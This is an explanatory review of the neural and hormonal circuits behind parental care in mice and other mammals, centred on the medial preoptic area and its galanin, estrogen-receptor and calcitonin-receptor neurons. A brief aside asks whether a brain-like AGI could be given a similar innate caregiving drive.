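# The Neural and Hormonal Control of Parental Care in Mammals, and What a Brain-Like AGI Could Copy from It

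## What parental care is and how its brain basis is studied

Parental care is anything a parent does that benefits its offspring, often while lowering the parent's own chances of surviving or mating again. Mammals have few young compared with other vertebrates and devote a lot of time and energy to each one. In many species, including humans, a newborn cannot feed itself, keep warm or escape a predator, so it dies without an adult. Lactation alone can raise a mother's daily energy use up to fourfold (West and Capellini, 2016, *Male care and life history traits in mammals*).

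Evolutionary theory explains why parental care can be worthwhile despite its demands on the parent. A separate question is which neurons and hormones make an adult approach a squealing pup instead of ignoring or killing it. Biologists can now answer a fair amount of that question, mostly for rats and mice. A recent review, *Neural circuits for mammalian parental behaviour* (Jamieson and Kohl, 2026), describes a network that runs through much of the brain, with one small region, the medial preoptic area (MPOA), as its hub.

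### The behavior, and who performs it

A mother mouse cares for her litter through a few behaviors that vary little from one mother to another. She builds a nest, licks and grooms the pups, and crouches over them to nurse them and keep them warm. When a pup strays, she carries it back in her mouth, which biologists call pup retrieval. While lactating, she also attacks unfamiliar adults that threaten the litter.

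Miyamichi (2024) notes in *Neural basis for behavioral plasticity during the parental life-stage transition in mice* that pup retrieval is the standard laboratory measure of care. Retrieval has a clear start and finish, and an experimenter can count it. But this means many findings about "parental behavior" are strictly about carrying pups, and nursing may depend on other neurons.

Many adults do not care for pups. Some avoid them, and some kill them (infanticide). Virgin male laboratory mice often attack pups, but *Cellular Composition of the Preoptic Area Regulating Sleep, Parental, and Sexual Behavior* describes how the same male will retrieve them once he has mated and lived with a female. This switch is very useful to experimenters because they can study opposite responses to the same kind of pup in one animal.

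Mothers provide care in essentially every mammal species, since only they make milk. Estimates of how many species have male care vary. Jamieson and Kohl put the share at 3–5%, while West and Capellini give about 10% and found male care in 65 of the 529 species in their own dataset. The estimates probably differ because of what counts as male care. Khadraoui, Merritt and colleagues (2022), in *Post-mating parental behavior trajectories differ across four species of deer mice*, use a figure of about 5% for species in which both parents give robust care, nearly all of them monogamous. West and Capellini count any male that feeds, carries, grooms or huddles with the young, or that feeds the mother. The lower figure is a better guide to how often fathers regularly share in care.

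West and Capellini estimate that lactation in a 10 kg mammal lasts 104 days in species with male care and 135 days in species without it. This is a comparison between species, so we can't tell from it whether male care or shorter lactation came first.

Jamieson and Kohl report that individuals other than the parents help look after infants in 30–50% of mammal species, a behavior known as alloparenting. They put cooperative breeding, where helpers are a regular part of raising the young, at 10–20%. But Lukas and Clutton-Brock (2017), in *Climate and the distribution of cooperative breeding in mammals*, put it below 1% of mammal species, because they count only those in which most groups have non-breeding helpers.

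The strict counts may in turn miss species. Ben Mocha, Woith and colleagues (2025), in *An integrative, peer‐reviewed and open‐source cooperative‐breeding database (Co‐BreeD)*, searched field records for populations in which more than 5% of litters had helpers. They found care by helpers in 9–30% of the mammals in their database that earlier datasets had listed as lacking it, depending on the dataset. They class humans as cooperative breeders.

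Mothers, fathers and unrelated helpers perform much the same acts of care, so it seems unlikely that each kind of caregiver evolved its own wiring for them. Jamieson and Kohl infer that all of them share one core circuit, which hormones and experience engage to different degrees. Their inference rests on plausibility, but experiments in mice have since given it a good deal of support.

### Where in the brain, and by what signals

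The hypothalamus lies at the base of the brain, just above the pituitary gland. It is small and evolutionarily very old, and it manages hunger, thirst, body temperature, sleep and mating as well as parental care. The MPOA is at its front end. The bed nucleus of the stria terminalis (BNST) is close by and belongs to an extended system around the amygdala, a cluster of cells deep in each temporal lobe. The amygdala and its neighbors help assign good or bad value to smells and sounds.

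The midbrain forms the top of the brainstem. It contains the ventral tegmental area (VTA), whose dopamine neurons support learning from reward, and the periaqueductal gray, which helps turn a motivational state into movements such as the nursing posture. The cortex, the folded outer sheet that makes up most of the human brain, does more of the learning. For example, the auditory cortex in mice changes its response to pup calls with experience.

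Two kinds of chemical signal act on all of these regions. A hormone travels in the blood and can affect any organ that has receptors for it. A neuropeptide is a short chain of amino acids that one neuron releases and other neurons detect, so its effect depends on where in the brain it is released. Some molecules act as both. Oxytocin in the blood makes the uterus contract and the breast eject milk, while oxytocin that neurons release inside the brain changes how other neurons respond to infants. A blood test is therefore a poor guide to how much oxytocin the brain received. Similarly, the pituitary secretes prolactin to support milk production, and prolactin also acts on neurons in the MPOA.

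### What each method can prove

A biologist who says that certain neurons "control" parental care might mean that the neurons are active during care, that care fails without them (they are necessary), or that switching them on is enough to produce it (they are sufficient). Each claim needs a different experiment, and researchers have tested all three for the medial preoptic area (MPOA).

The oldest way to look for activity is Fos mapping. Neurons switch on a gene called *c-Fos* after they fire hard, and researchers can stain brain slices for its product. They have to kill the animal first, so each animal yields a single picture that combines activity over many minutes. The MPOA stains strongly after an animal has cared for pups. But the picture doesn't show the order of events, so researchers can't tell whether the neurons caused the animal to retrieve a pup or responded to the feel of the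 pup in its mouth.

Recording from neurons in a moving animal shows when they fire relative to its behavior. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Medial preoptic area in mice is capable of mediating sexually dimorphic behaviors*, used a virus to make MPOA neurons produce a protein that glows more brightly when calcium enters the cell, as it does when a neuron fires, and measured the glow through an optic fiber. The signal rose by about 32% when a pup or a female entered the cage but did not change in response to inanimate objects. It also rose before the mouse picked up a pup, as expected if the neurons' activity helps cause that behavior. The signal showed no consistent change while the mouse crouched over pups.

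However, the correlation between the number of these climbs and the number of retrievals was 0.48, short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. This kind of fiber also records the combined signal of thousands of cells, so it cannot show what any single neuron is doing.

To show that a brain region is necessary for a behavior, an experimenter has to remove it. Jamieson and Kohl report that in classic lesion studies, damage to the MPOA abolished retrieval, grooming and nest building in female rats but left movement and perception broadly intact. The intact movement matters because a rat that cannot walk will also fail to retrieve pups. Later studies repeated the result in mice, sheep and marmosets. But a lesion destroys every type of cell in the damaged area, and the MPOA contains many types with unrelated functions.

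Newer methods let researchers kill only the cells that make a given molecule. Miyamichi reports that killing the MPOA neurons that make the peptide galanin made both sexes much worse parents. To test whether cells need a particular signal, researchers can instead remove a single gene from them, typically by breeding mice that make a DNA-cutting enzyme only in that cell type. Deleting an estrogen receptor from the galanin neurons alone had the same effect on pregnant mice as deleting it throughout the MPOA, which narrows down where estrogen acts. Deleting a gene from the whole body gives weaker evidence because the animal grows up without it and may compensate.

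Researchers can use light to silence neurons for just a few seconds, which lets them test whether the neurons are necessary at a particular step of a behavior. *Reproductive function and behaviors*, a review of estrogen receptors in the brain, describes such experiments on MPOA neurons that carry one of those receptors. Silencing them after a female had begun to approach a pup interfered with contact, and silencing them after she had begun a retrieval kept her from completing it. Silencing them after she had begun to crouch had no effect. These neurons are therefore necessary for retrieval but not for crouching once it has started. The recordings by Wei and colleagues also suggest this.

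Wei and colleagues tested whether activating MPOA neurons is enough to make mice retrieve pups. They gave these neurons in adult virgin mice a light-sensitive channel, so that a pulse of blue light made them fire (a technique called optogenetics). About 70% of the mice retrieved pups during the light. Males did so as readily as females, although virgin males hardly ever retrieve on their own, so males evidently have the wiring for retrieval even when they don't use it. If there was a nest, roughly 70% of the light-triggered retrievals ended with the pup inside it, about the same rate as when females retrieve spontaneously.

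The same light stimulation also made the mice retrieve rubber blocks. About half of them mounted a female when one was present, and some mounted males or even a young rat. Mice capable of both responses chose between them at random when offered a female and pups together. The light activated every kind of neuron it could reach, in a pattern the brain may never produce by itself. Stimulating the MPOA is sufficient to produce retrieval, but this is much weaker evidence that the mice felt anything like concern for the pups, and their retrieval of rubber blocks counts against that interpretation.

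Drugs can also control neurons, but more slowly. In chemogenetics, researchers give chosen neurons an artificial receptor that only a particular drug activates, and the effect lasts for an hour or more. Combined with Fos staining, the method can show which neurons influence which others. In *Cell Type-Specific Hormonal Signaling Configures Hypothalamic Circuits for Parenting*, a drug activated one group of hypothalamic neurons in mothers with no pups present, and the share of neurons showing Fos in a care-related MPOA population rose from 7.7% to 48.1%.

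Side effects are a worry over such long periods. Li and colleagues (2026), in *Paternal behavior is controlled by preoptic Trpc5 neurons*, found that activating MPOA neurons that have estrogen receptors made virgin males less likely to attack pups, but also steadily lowered their body temperature. The experimenters tested behavior at 30 minutes, when the mice were still moving normally, but a cooling mouse might be less aggressive for reasons that have little to do with parenting.

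Even with all three kinds of evidence, it is not obvious which brain regions count as part of a "parental circuit". Jamieson and Kohl leave open whether a region must be selectively active during care and also necessary or sufficient for it, or whether adjusting care is enough. The stricter definition would exclude much of the cortex. It might also exclude some of the MPOA, because neurons there also take part in mating and in torpor, a state of lowered body temperature and activity.

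### From mice to humans, and a question for AI

Almost none of these experiments is possible in people. Researchers mostly rely on brain imaging, usually functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a stand-in for neural activity. Mothers show stronger responses in reward regions to infant cues, often more so for their own infant than for a stranger's, and Jamieson and Kohl note that these responses correlate with measures of attachment. These scans are evidence only of activity. They are also too coarse to separate galanin cells from the cells beside them, because the smallest unit of a typical scan contains hundreds of thousands of neurons.

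The case for applying mouse findings to humans therefore rests on shared anatomy and hormones, with support from the few experiments in other primates. The marmoset lesions give some support for extending the MPOA findings in particular. But Wei and colleagues point out that parental behavior depends heavily on learning in humans and other primates, and more on instinct in many other species. Miyamichi adds that the human frontal cortex has expanded enormously, and that how it interacts with the older circuits during care is largely unexplored. Laboratory mice are also an odd model for a species whose fathers and grandmothers help to raise children. Jamieson and Kohl say it remains unclear whether differences in care between species come from adjustments to a common circuit or from different wiring.

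It is reasonable to assume for now that humans have some version of the hypothalamic machinery, and that it controls a parent's behavior less directly than in the animals studied. It is much less safe to assume that the exact cell types and hormonal triggers are the same in humans.

This biology has also attracted interest as a possible model for brain-like AGI, a hypothetical general artificial intelligence that would learn and choose by algorithms similar in kind to those of the human brain. Such a system would need an innate source of motivation. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes assigns this role in humans to the hypothalamus and brainstem. Parental care is a rare case of an inborn drive that leads a strong, capable animal to make sacrifices to look after a weak one. This raises the question of whether a designer could build an equivalent drive into a machine that leads it to look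 after humans.

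## How infants are recognized by smell, sound, touch and sight

An adult has to find an infant and recognize it as one before it can care for it or attack it. Rodents use several senses for this, depending partly on how close they are. Jamieson and Kohl explain that sounds and airborne odors help an adult locate a pup from across the cage. Once the adult's snout is on the pup, touch matters, as do chemicals that don't evaporate and can only be detected on contact. Researchers know much less about sight, because they run most rodent tests in darkness or dim light.

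### Calls and odors at a distance

A mouse pup that has strayed from the nest emits ultrasonic calls. Experience changes how the auditory cortex responds to these calls, and so does motherhood itself, partly through oxytocin. To recognize the calls and retrieve pups efficiently by ear, female mice need the left primary auditory cortex, but not the right, along with the nearby temporal association cortex.

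The posterior intralaminar thalamus, a small group of cells deep in the brain, relays information about pup calls to hypothalamic neurons that make oxytocin (Valtcheva and colleagues, 2023, as described by Jamieson and Kohl). A crying pup can therefore make its mother release oxytocin. A recent preprint reports that a pathway from the auditory cortex to the inferior colliculus, a hearing center in the midbrain, also contributes to retrieval.

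Sensory neurons in the lining of the nose detect airborne odors and send signals to the main olfactory bulb at the front of the brain. The bulb passes the signals to the cortex, the amygdala (including its medial part) and the BNST. The medial amygdala and the BNST connect to the hypothalamic circuits for parental care.

*Mother–Young Bonding*, a review of domesticated mammals, reports that newborn odors are aversive to females that aren't lactating but are a key trigger of maternal motivation after birth. Wu, Autry and colleagues (2014), in *Galanin neurons in the medial preoptic area govern parental behavior*, note that virgin rats also find unfamiliar pups aversive and care for them only after continuous exposure or hormone treatment. But virgin female laboratory mice usually look after pups straight away, so results from them may not apply to species whose females need more preparation.

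Smell also affects hearing. In female mice with experience of pups, signals about pup odor travel through the basolateral amygdala to the auditory cortex and change how it represents pup calls. Jamieson and Kohl suggest that this helps a mother locate a pup before she reaches it.

### Touch at the mouth and the nipple

A mother rat retrieves pups poorly when experimenters numb the area around her mouth. The relevant signals probably travel through the infraorbital nerve, which serves the upper lip and whiskers. However, numbness may also make it harder for her to grip a pup, so poor retrieval doesn't necessarily mean that she failed to recognize it.

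Researchers have mapped the effects of suckling better than those of any other kind of touch. In rats, suckling activates neurons in the posterior intralaminar thalamus, the same region that relays pup calls in mice. These neurons help trigger the release of oxytocin and prolactin. Some of them make the peptide TIP39 and connect to the galanin neurons of the MPOA, so touch has a fairly short path to the center of the care circuit.

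There is some evidence that this peptide affects maternal behavior. *Neuropeptide TIP39 as a pluripotent brain molecule* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which mouse mothers without the TIP39 receptor showed less maternal behavior and more depression-like behavior than normal mothers. It is hard to tell whether they were less active parents because they missed the feel of their pups or because of a general change in mood.

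### What happens when a sense is missing

In 1956, Frank Beach and Julian Jaynes tested how losing one or more senses affected maternal behavior in lactating rats. According to Jamieson and Kohl's summary, removing one sense had little effect on maternal responses, while removing two or more caused strong deficits. The cues that pups provide are therefore partly redundant.

The rat experiments suggest that losing one sense has little effect on maternal behavior, but this is too strong as a rule for rodents and doesn't mean that the senses are interchangeable. In mice, disrupting the main olfactory system impairs maternal behavior, especially retrieval, and Gandelman and colleagues reported in 1971 that removing the olfactory bulbs eliminated maternal behavior altogether. Mice may rely on smell more than rats do. Removing the bulbs is also a crude way to block smell, since it destroys brain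 tissue that processes both airborne odors and contact chemicals.

Okabe and colleagues (2013) found that mother mice were more strongly drawn to pup odor and pup calls together than to either alone. The combination also produced more Fos staining in both the BNST and the MPOA. Individual neurons in these regions may combine smell and sound, or odor may activate one set of neurons and calls another. Either could explain the increase, so a count of stained cells can't distinguish between them.

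### How a pup's cues provoke attack

Much of the evidence on why virgin male mice attack pups concerns the vomeronasal organ, a second smell organ in the nose that specializes in detecting social chemicals, many of them by contact. *The Role of Olfactory Genes in the Expression of Rodent Paternal Care* reports that its signals pass through the accessory olfactory bulb to the amygdala and the BNST, and from there to the MPOA. The medial amygdala receives input from both smell systems, so it can combine what a mouse smells at a distance with what it detects on contact.

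Tachikawa, Yoshihara and Kuroda (2013), in *Behavioral Transition from Attack to Parenting in Male Mice*, surgically removed the vomeronasal organ from virgin males. The males stopped attacking pups and began to care for them. The same operation did not change the parental behavior of fathers, according to the Society for Neuroscience (2013), the study's publisher. Fathers evidently recognize pups well enough without the organ.

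Pups also activated the vomeronasal neurons of fathers less than those of virgin males, according to RIKEN's *The parenting switch* (2013), an account of the study from the institute where the team worked. *Detection of pup odors by non-canonical adult vomeronasal neurons* found that one unusual group of these neurons responded to pup odor in virgin males but not in parents. Some of the change from attacker to father therefore seems to happen in the nose, before the signal reaches the brain.

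Wu and colleagues reached a similar result genetically, using virgin males that lacked TRPC2, an ion channel that vomeronasal neurons need to signal. The experimenters placed four unfamiliar pups in the far corner of each male's home cage and scored whether he attacked them, ignored them, or gathered them into a nest and crouched over them. Males without the channel attacked far less than their normal brothers, and many of them cared for the pups, though less thoroughly than females with the same mutation. These males' MPOA neurons showed strong Fos activity, as they do in fathers and virgin females, while those of normal virgin males showed little.

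The surgery can damage neighboring tissue, and the mutation has wider social effects, since males without vomeronasal signaling mount other males as well as females. Because the two methods have different weaknesses, their agreement strengthens the conclusion that virgin males can recognize a pup and care for it, but signals from the vomeronasal organ normally prevent them from doing so.

Isogai, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Multisensory Logic of Infant-Directed Aggression by Males*, used fake pups to narrow down which cues provoke males to attack. Virgin males attack dead pups, so the calls, warmth and movement of a live pup aren't essential. They also attack in complete darkness, so they don't need sight. The experimenters made silicone dummies with the size, shape and texture of a pup and swabbed them with extract from pups' salivary glands. Males attacked these dummies for longer than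 dummies swabbed with salt solution or with adult male urine, although male urine reliably provokes fights between adults. Dead pups provoked quicker and more sustained attacks than the dummies, so the dummies still lacked some relevant cue.

Shape mattered as much as smell. A silicone brick about the size of a pup provoked no attacks, even when it carried pup saliva, and a smooth blob with a pup's curves but no legs didn't reliably provoke them. When the experimenters gave the brick legs and a tail, males attacked it, though less than they attacked the realistic dummy. High-speed video showed males exploring pups closely with the nose and mouth, probably to feel for the limbs.

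Isogai and colleagues identified seven vomeronasal receptors that respond to pups, which together accounted for about 92% of the vomeronasal neurons that pups activated. All seven also respond to adult mice. Two of the chemicals involved are a salivary protein and hemoglobin, the oxygen carrier in blood. *Pregnancy Changes the Response of the Vomeronasal and Olfactory Systems to Pups* reports that both cover a pup's body after birth, with the saliva coming from the mother. The search found no single chemical that identifies a pup, and the male seems to recognize one from a combination of common chemicals and a particular body shape.

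Researchers disagree about which receptors matter most. Isogai and colleagues deleted two receptors from a family called V2R and showed that they contribute to attacks on infants. Trouillet and colleagues implicated neurons that use a different family, V1R, and the signaling protein Gαi2. *Parenting*, a review of the circuits, reports that deleting this protein also reduced attacks. The two findings are compatible, since Isogai and colleagues' list of seven includes receptors from both families and an attack may depend on several signals.

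The same chemical can also have different effects in different animals. Hemoglobin, for example, contributes to attack in virgin males. *Hemoglobin in the blood acts as a chemosensory signal* traced the response to it through the brain. The signal reached the medial amygdala in both sexes, but it activated the upper part of the ventromedial hypothalamus only in lactating females. These females responded by digging and rearing up on their hind legs.

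The medial amygdala may be one of the places where these responses diverge. Jamieson and Kohl describe experiments in which using light to activate a group of inhibitory neurons there made female mice groom pups. Weak stimulation had the same effect in males, but stronger stimulation could make males kill them. They also describe vomeronasal signals as part of how juvenile mice come to care for pups. The vomeronasal organ therefore supplies information about the pup, and whether that information leads to attack depends on the animal's age, sex and reproductive state, and on the attack circuits further along.

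### Why an unpleasant call can lead to care

A caring adult may not find everything about a pup appealing. Virgin female mice can find its distress calls aversive, as Jamieson and Kohl note, but the same calls lead females to fetch the pup.

Lecca and colleagues (2023) found a pathway that may explain this. Pup distress calls act through inputs from the BNST to activate neurons in the lateral habenula, a small region that responds to unpleasant or disappointing events. The activity of these neurons reflects the negative feeling the calls produce, and they are also active while a female retrieves a pup. In a separate experiment, damaging the lateral habenula or silencing it for a long period disrupted retrieval and nest building in first-time mothers.

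The female may retrieve the pup partly to make its calls stop. Similarly, a human baby's crying is unpleasant to hear and often stops when somebody picks the baby up. But an animal can also escape the noise by walking away, or stop it by killing the pup. An aversive call therefore produces care reliably only if something else about the pup, or about the adult's state, makes the adult prefer to approach and help. The habenula experiments show that circuits for unpleasant feelings take part in care, but not that relief is the mother's main reason for retrieving.

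Adults may also differ in how much a pup's distress affects them. Mouse fathers retrieve pups more slowly and less consistently than mothers, and *A circuit from the locus coeruleus* (2023) proposes that fathers are less sensitive to distressed pups. Brain-wide Fos mapping found a sex difference in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, during interactions with pups. This is consistent with the proposal, but fathers could also be slower for other reasons.

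### A projection that responds to pups but not to recorded calls

Signals from different senses don't all reach the same cells. Carta and colleagues (2025) studied the fibers that run from galanin neurons in the MPOA to the perifornical area, a nearby part of the hypothalamus that contains neurons promoting neglect. In female mice, these fibers responded to live pups and pup odor but not to recorded pup calls or objects that resembled pups.

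This projection therefore responds more selectively than it would if it detected anything small and pup-shaped. Smell seems to be enough to activate it, while sound alone is not. Habenula neurons do respond to distress calls, which suggests that odor and sound affect care through partly separate channels. Calls can still affect the MPOA, since Okabe and colleagues found that adding calls to odor increased activity there. Other galanin neurons, or other cells in the region, may receive that information.

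### Infant faces and the human case

Mouse experiments are of little help in understanding sight, the sense people probably rely on most when responding to a baby. The experiments also rely heavily on the vomeronasal organ, which most anatomists consider non-functional in adult humans. Even so, a few crude physical features can trigger a response to an infant in mice, and a similar effect is well known in humans.

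In 1943 the Austrian ethologist Konrad Lorenz proposed that adults respond with tenderness to a set of proportions he called the baby schema: a large head, a high forehead, big eyes set low in the face, round cheeks and short limbs. He thought that dolls and adult animals with these proportions, such as Pekingese dogs, evoke the same response. On this account, the proportions trigger protective feelings directly, without the adult first having to recognize a human infant.

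The silicone pups are the closest mouse parallel, but a loose one, because the mice attacked them and probably felt the critical features instead of seeing them. Jamieson and Kohl report that the reward regions that respond to infants in human brain scans include the ventral striatum, which contains the nucleus accumbens. This response fits Lorenz's idea but is weak evidence for it, because a mother looking at a picture of her own baby may be responding to the shape of the face or to knowing whose face it is. Separating the two requires pictures of unfamiliar infants that differ only in their proportions.

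## The preoptic neurons that drive caregiving

Signals about a pup's smell, calls and touch all reach the medial preoptic area (MPOA). Lesion studies, beginning with Michael Numan's work in 1974, tied this region to care in rats and later in mice, sheep and marmosets. A lesion can also cut nerve fibers that pass through a region, so the effects might not have come from damage to the MPOA's own cells. But *Neuroendocrine Regulation and Neural Circuitry of Parenthood* (Leff-Gelman, Pellón-Díaz and colleagues, 2025) reports that excitotoxins, which kill neurons and largely spare passing fibers, also disrupt maternal behavior.

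Conversely, Jamieson and Kohl note that electrically stimulating the MPOA, or delivering estradiol or prolactin directly into it, can make virgin females and males behave somewhat like mothers.

The marmoset work is the closest to the human case, since marmosets are primates whose fathers and older siblings help with infants. *A calcitonin receptor-expressing subregion of the medial preoptic area* (Shinozuka, Yano-Nashimoto et al., 2022) linked one part of the MPOA to how well marmosets tolerate infants that aren't their own.

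In rats, the upper outer part of the MPOA seems to matter most for retrieval, according to *Cellular Composition of the Preoptic Area Regulating Sleep, Parental, and Sexual Behavior*. In mice, Kumi Kuroda's group at RIKEN narrowed the search to the central part, but even this contains more than seven kinds of neurons, so researchers have sorted the cells by the molecules they make. Most of the work is on neurons that make galanin, estrogen receptor alpha or the calcitonin receptor. Experimenters use these molecules to target cells, and one neuron can make several of them.

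### Galanin neurons

Wu and colleagues let mice interact with pups and then checked which genes the recently active MPOA cells expressed. Galanin stood out most among the markers they tested. Galanin neurons made up about 44% of the active cells in mothers, 38% in virgin females and 33% in fathers. Galanin is a useful but imprecise marker for caregiving neurons, because more than half of the active cells did not make it, and only about a quarter of the galanin neurons in females, and a sixth in fathers, were active.

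The team then injected a virus that made galanin neurons produce a fragment of diphtheria toxin, which killed about 60% of them on average. Fifteen virgin females that lost more than half of these neurons retrieved fewer pups, crouched over them less and built less of a nest than 15 controls, and some attacked the pups. Only 2 of 14 fathers with similar losses cared for pups, compared with 9 of 12 controls. Most mothers with similar losses also failed to retrieve pups, while control mothers retrieved all four.

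General damage to the MPOA is an unlikely explanation. Wu and colleagues killed about 70% of a different group of MPOA neurons in males, those that make the enzyme tyrosine hydroxylase, and parenting didn't change. Virgin females with more surviving galanin neurons tended to spend more time on care (a correlation of 0.46 across 23 animals). The correlation in fathers was weaker and not statistically significant.

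Some virgin females attacked pups after losing galanin neurons, but mothers and fathers that lost them only neglected pups. Wu and colleagues infer that mating suppresses the attack circuits independently of these neurons.

The activation experiment used six virgin males, with a light in the MPOA switched on whenever a male's snout touched a pup. The males attacked in 2 of 18 trials with the light and in 18 of 19 without it. Repeated trials on six animals are weaker evidence than single trials on 37 would be, but the difference in attack rates is very large. *A Neuro-hormonal Circuit for Paternal Behavior Controlled by a Hypothalamic Network Oscillation* separately confirms that activating these neurons drives care in male mice.

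The stimulated males groomed the pups at length but did not retrieve them. In eight fathers, the light increased grooming and reduced crouching. So mice need galanin neurons to retrieve pups, but activating these neurons as a group doesn't cause retrieval.

### Estrogen-receptor neurons

Neurons with estrogen receptor alpha (called *Esr1* neurons, after the receptor's gene) are more closely linked to retrieval. Miyamichi describes experiments in which these neurons became more active as a mouse approached a pup and began to retrieve it, and in which activating them with light triggered retrieval. These results agree with the silencing experiments on the same neurons and with Wei and colleagues' finding that stimulating the MPOA more broadly triggers retrieval.

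This has led to an oversimplification, found in *Distinct roles of amylin and oxytocin signaling in intrafamilial social behaviors*, that *Esr1* neurons mediate retrieval and galanin neurons mediate grooming. Killing galanin neurons badly impairs retrieval, and Jamieson and Kohl report that about 80% of galanin neurons have the estrogen receptor.

It is odd that stimulating galanin neurons doesn't cause retrieval if most of them are also *Esr1* neurons. One possible explanation is that many *Esr1* neurons make no galanin, and these supply a signal that retrieval needs. Wu and colleagues similarly suggest that some parts of care require other neurons to be active at the same time. The light may also have activated the galanin neurons in an unnatural pattern that suits grooming better than retrieval.

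### Calcitonin-receptor neurons and retrieval under risk

Kuroda's group stained the central MPOA of caregiving mice for 20 candidate genes and a marker of recent activity. The calcitonin receptor gene overlapped most with the activity marker. Despite its name, the receptor responds in the brain to amylin, a different peptide that other MPOA neurons make.

*Calcitonin receptor signaling in the medial preoptic area enables risk-taking maternal care* (Yoshihara et al., 2021) found that females need these neurons to care for pups, whether or not the pups are their own. When the team silenced the neurons, virgin females left pups scattered around the cage, and they still did so after giving birth to their own. Neuroscience News reports that nursing and nest building also suffered, and that many pups could not have survived without the experimenters' help. Activating the neurons with a drug stopped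 virgin males from killing pups.

Mothers had more of these neurons than virgin females, males or fathers. To test whether the receptor itself contributes to mothers' stronger motivation, the team moved the retrieval test to an elevated maze, whose exposed arms mice find somewhat frightening. Virgin females that retrieved pups in their home cage refused to do so on the maze, while mothers always retrieved them. When the team cut the amount of receptor by about half, mothers hesitated and took much longer to retrieve the pups. Reducing amylin also impaired care under risk.

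In a RIKEN announcement (2021), Kuroda describes the extra receptor as "a push in the brain" that suppresses self-interest and the tendency to avoid danger. The maze result supports a role for the receptor in risky care, but a mother may have hesitated because she wanted the pup less or because the maze frightened her more. Testing how she explores the same maze without pups would help to separate these explanations.

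Jamieson and Kohl report that 70–85% of the calcitonin-receptor neurons in mothers also have estrogen receptor alpha, but only about 20% make galanin. So the galanin and calcitonin-receptor groups are mostly different cells. Losing either group impairs care. Miyamichi considers the calcitonin-receptor neurons the most clearly defined population for parental behavior so far. By contrast, the galanin and *Esr1* groups each contain about a dozen cell types when researchers sort the cells by overall gene expression.

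### Separate outputs for grooming, motivation and other adults

A neuron's effect also depends on where it sends its signals. In *Functional circuit architecture underlying parental behaviour*, Kohl, Babayan and colleagues (2018) traced the connections of galanin neurons in mice. They found direct inputs from more than 20 brain areas and outputs to about 20, many of them the same areas. When the team injected differently colored tracers into pairs of target areas, few galanin neurons took up both. Most of these neurons therefore send their main output to one target, and neurons with different targets form largely separate pools.

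The pools receive broadly similar inputs in different proportions. They also differ in how much they take part in care. After females cared for pups, more than half of the neurons that project to the periaqueductal gray showed Fos, compared with under 10% of those that project to the ventromedial hypothalamus.

Kohl and colleagues then recorded from three pools during care and used light to switch their outputs on or off. They also measured how much a mouse wanted to reach the pups by counting how often it climbed over a barrier to get to them.

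| Target of the galanin neurons | Activity during care | Effect of activation | Effect of inhibition in virgin females |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periaqueductal gray | Rose during grooming | More grooming in both sexes, fewer attacks by virgin males, no change in barrier crossing | Less grooming |
| Ventral tegmental area (VTA) | No significant change overall; weak response on entering the nest in 4 of 12 mice | More barrier crossing in both sexes, no change in how they treated pups | Less barrier crossing |
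| Medial amygdala | Rose during most kinds of care | Less fighting between males, less sniffing of a male intruder by females | No clear effect |

The inhibition tests used 10 or 11 females for each pool, and most of the activation tests used about 10 mice of each sex. These groups are modest, but the two kinds of test agree for grooming and barrier crossing. Stimulating the pathway for either behavior made that behavior more frequent, and inhibiting the pathway made it less frequent.

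In the barrier test, virgin males climbed the barrier more often when the VTA pathway was active, but then attacked the pups. The pathway increases the motivation to reach pups, while other circuits determine how the males treat the pups once they get there.

The weak recordings from the VTA pool are harder to explain, because inhibiting the pool's output clearly reduced barrier crossing. The recordings took place in a home cage with eight to ten pups and no barrier, so the mice may have needed little extra motivation. The signal could also have been too small for the optical fiber to detect.

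Galanin neurons also connect to hormone-producing cells in the paraventricular nucleus, another part of the hypothalamus. More of them contacted oxytocin neurons in females, and more contacted vasopressin and stress-hormone neurons in males. Kohl and colleagues mapped these connections but did not test what they do, so it is unclear whether the sex difference affects behavior.

### One retrieval, from cue to movement

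No single experiment has followed a retrieval through the brain from start to finish, but the separate findings fit together into a plausible sequence.

When a mouse hears and smells a pup, the auditory cortex helps it turn toward the call, while the amygdala and the BNST pass odor information to the hypothalamus. As the mouse approaches, *Esr1* neurons in the MPOA become more active. These neurons are mostly inhibitory, as are about 90% of galanin neurons, so they often promote behavior through disinhibition, by silencing other inhibitory cells that were suppressing it.

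Miyamichi describes this arrangement in the VTA, where *Esr1* neurons connect mostly to non-dopamine cells that probably restrain the dopamine neurons. Quieting these cells should allow dopamine release, which helps the mouse learn to retrieve pups efficiently. Researchers have shown the connection and the dopamine activity during retrieval, but it is still partly an inference that one leads to the other. Nobody knows whether the pathway does the same in males.

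When a mouse reaches a pup and sniffs it, the galanin neurons become strongly active. To retrieve the pup, the mouse must then grip and lift it. Jamieson and Kohl report that inhibitory MPOA neurons that project to the periaqueductal gray drive retrieval in both sexes, while the galanin neurons that project there drive grooming. In lactating rats, damage toward the front of the periaqueductal gray disrupts retrieval, while damage further back affects the arched nursing posture and attacks on intruders. Different parts of the periaqueductal gray therefore seem to support different maternal acts.

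Kohl and colleagues found evidence of disinhibition in grooming too. The galanin neurons connect to inhibitory cells in the periaqueductal gray, not excitatory ones, and a drug that blocks inhibition there makes animals lick and groom pups more. The retrieval pathway may work similarly, but the grooming experiments can't establish that.

The mouse's galanin neurons are active as it carries the pup into the nest. After the mouse puts the pup down and crouches over the litter, the signal from these neurons no longer rises. The medial prefrontal cortex seems to help order these behaviors, since disrupting it in rats impairs the sequence of retrieval and nesting.

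### A command to act or an inclination to care

Researchers disagree about what MPOA neurons contribute to this sequence. Kohl and colleagues suggested that the galanin pools control particular components of care, much as separate groups of neurons in the spinal cord control different phases of a step. Jamieson and Kohl (Johannes Kohl worked on both papers) now lean toward the view that the galanin neurons as a whole may mainly represent a motivational state, an inclination to care that biases the animal toward whichever action suits the situation. The animal would then retrieve a pup outside the nest and groom a dirty one inside it.

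Recordings of the whole galanin population mostly suggest that these neurons signal a state rather than a particular movement. Kohl and colleagues recorded from four mothers, three virgin females and five fathers. In all three groups, the neurons were active while the mice sniffed, groomed and retrieved pups and carried them into the nest. Similar mouth movements without pups did not activate the neurons, and adult mice activated them little, if at all. In mothers, activity also fell while they ate, groomed themselves or sniffed food. The activity therefore tracks interaction with pups more closely than it tracks any one movement.

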